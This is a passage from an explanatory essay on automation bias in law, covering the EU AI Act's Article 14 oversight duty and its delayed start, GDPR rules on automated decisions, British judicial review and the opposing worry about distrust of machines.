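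| EU "right to be forgotten" | Search results about oneself | General standard | Removal of results when privacy outweighs the public interest |

A reviewer's deference to machines probably matters most under a general standard, because it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Precise rules can limit the harm. Under the American credit card law, for example, a company can't try to collect a disputed amount while it investigates, so the customer doesn't have to pay first and then persuade someone that the computer was wrong. By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

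Even an unbiased reviewer can correct only the errors that people challenge. Suppose a system wrongly refuses a group of people, a fifth of them appeal, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see. The right to contest then corrects 10% of all the errors. If less biased reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw, that share would rise to 16%. If the reviewers didn't change but half of the people appealed, it would rise to 25%. Making it easier to appeal could therefore help more than improving the reviewers.

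### The EU AI Act's rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent automation bias before anyone has to appeal a decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as education, hiring and asylum, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. These people must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

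Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, its provider can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, so some systems may remain outside the rule for years.

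The European Union also weakened a more general duty. Providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which controls the system's design and instructions. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls other causes of automation bias, including workload and training. A hospital could buy well-designed software and then give its doctors too little time to check its output. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include making these people aware of automation bias, which the article doesn't mention.

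The definition of high-risk also has a gap. Under some conditions, a system used in a sensitive area is exempt from the rules if it isn't meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether this applies before the system goes on sale. But because of automation bias, a system meant only to support a human decision can end up determining it. The exemption could therefore free some systems from the rule on automation bias by assuming that their users won't show it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter likewise criticises people who treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

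European data protection law may cover some of these cases. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a case about credit scores. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court asks whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if a person could have decided otherwise. If a bank clerk always follows the score, the decision could therefore count as automated, even if the clerk knew about automation bias and the provider had complied with Article 14 of the AI Act.

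### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers cannot meet the awareness duty just by adding a paragraph to the user manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The experiments support them. The warning in the hiring task led to more checking but no clear improvement in decisions. The flight experiment in which people learned about automation bias is the best evidence for the duty, but the improvement it found did not extend to omission errors.

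Holding people accountable for accuracy and letting them experience a machine's failures have better support, though mostly from simulations. Both do more than raise awareness of automation bias. A person can understand the bias and still skip a check because nobody will ask about the result. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly object that the Act addresses only awareness, since some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, don't make anyone more aware of it.

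Article 14 has a stronger rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Skitka's pairs, who shared the monitoring, did not do significantly better than people flying alone, but the Act requires separate checks. If each checker accepts 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 9%. If both defer to the same match score, the figure could be close to 30%. Hiding the score from the second checker might help more than adding a third checker.

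### How to prove that someone over-relied

The duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, if automation bias occurs, it could serve as evidence that a provider or deployer had failed in this duty. But a legal case may concern only one decision, which is rarely enough to show that someone was biased.

Even several known errors may not be enough to show automation bias. Suppose a computer gave an official ten wrong recommendations and the official accepted eight. An official who would have made the same mistake half the time without a computer would still make it in at least eight of ten cases about 5% of the time. The court would also need to know how often the official would have been wrong unaided, and workplaces seldom have that figure.

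People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider defines fairness as selecting applicants from minority groups at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, it fails the provider's test because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. It is then unclear whether a manager who accepts the list has over-relied on the system.

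Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions staff received or use time stamps to see how quickly staff made decisions. In the hiring task, people who spent longer on the applicants' details tended to choose better, but speed is only a rough guide because a quick decision may also come from an expert or an easy case.

Planting errors would give better evidence. *Check the box!* suggests that organisations deliberately add errors to a decision support system and point out any that people miss. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked in a similar way. Planted errors would give staff the kind of experience that helped in Bahner's training. An employer, and perhaps a court, could also use them to learn how often staff accept advice that is known to be wrong.

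Someone would have to intercept the planted errors before they affected a real applicant or patient. The employer would also have to record how often staff rejected correct advice, because frequent planted errors could make them distrust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think that empirical tests of human oversight could be the best way to address automation bias, but doubt that European authorities will want to require such expensive tests for every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with it.

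### Judicial review of officials who follow a computer

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. This may avoid some of the problems of proof. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that existing principles of British administrative law could apply to automation bias, although the courts had not yet used them in this way. Three of these principles correspond to different ways of over-relying on a computer:

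- An official must take account of relevant considerations, and might fail to do so by looking only at a risk score.
- An official with discretion must really exercise it, and might not do so by automatically following the computer's prompts.
- An official must make adequate inquiries, and might fail to do so by trusting the computer's information without learning the relevant facts.

If an official refuses a benefit without considering the applicant's medical report, the applicant can challenge that omission. The court doesn't need to decide whether the official ignored the report because of automation bias, carelessness or a lack of time. This gives the challenge an advantage over one based on a duty that depends on awareness.

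Other cases depend on showing that officials deferred to the machine. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that sorts applications by risk, where every application it marks as high-risk gets an adverse decision. This pattern could mean that officials follow the label blindly, or that the label is accurate. To tell the difference, a court would need detailed data about the decisions, which the government may not have collected or published. Data on how officials decided similar cases without the label would also help. Researchers had such data for the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County.

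Winning such a case may not change the outcome. Courts usually send an unlawful decision back to the authority to make again, so another official may look at the same application with advice from the same computer. The decision will improve only if the authority changes how its officials use the system.

### The opposing worry about distrust

In *Robophobia*, Woods argues that legal scholars worry too much about machines' bias against people and too little about people's bias against machines. He uses "robots" broadly, to include algorithms. He thinks the important question is whether a machine performs better than the current method, and that people often reject machines that do.

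Some of his evidence comes from medicine. Patients in several studies preferred a human provider even when researchers told them the machine was more effective, and some would pay significantly more for one. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% said they would consent to robot-assisted surgery. These findings are consistent with the experiments on algorithm aversion, but patients who prefer a human doctor aren't always misjudging accuracy, since they may also value being able to talk to someone.

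Woods also uses self-driving cars as an example. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona's governor shut down the company's programme but announced no policy change over the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes involving human drivers. Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles for American cars overall. The comparison is weak because drivers tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and can take over when the car gets into difficulty.

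Woods acknowledges that people sometimes over-rely on machines, even ones they distrusted at first. Most of his examples are about whether to adopt a machine, while Article 14 is about people who already work with one. A hospital might be too slow to buy a good diagnostic system, and its doctors might then follow it even when it is wrong. A law that addressed only one of these problems could make the other worse.

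Article 14 names only over-reliance, so it could lead people to override systems too often. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems to encourage this, which could be costly for the deployer and violate the rights of the people affected. They suggest that the legislators may have preferred human errors to errors that shift decisions to machines. That preference is defensible when the machine is barely better than the person. When the machine is much better, even a small increase in rejected correct advice can outweigh the errors prevented, according to the formula for judging a warning.

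Experiments with officials also cast doubt on the assumption that they are especially likely to defer to machines. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants, which compared how people responded to the same numerical prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. People were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the studies. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the expert. That study took place shortly after a scandal about an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities had used to select benefit claims for scrutiny. Kazim and Tomlinson think that automation bias might still develop among officials who use a reliable system for years.

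Human overrides can also introduce a different bias. In Kentucky, judges setting bail received recommendations based on an algorithm's risk scores. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research by Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. Part of the difference arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, but individual judges also treated moderate-risk black and white defendants differently. A rule that only discouraged over-reliance on the algorithm would not have helped the defendants treated more harshly, because the judges were already overriding its recommendations in those cases.
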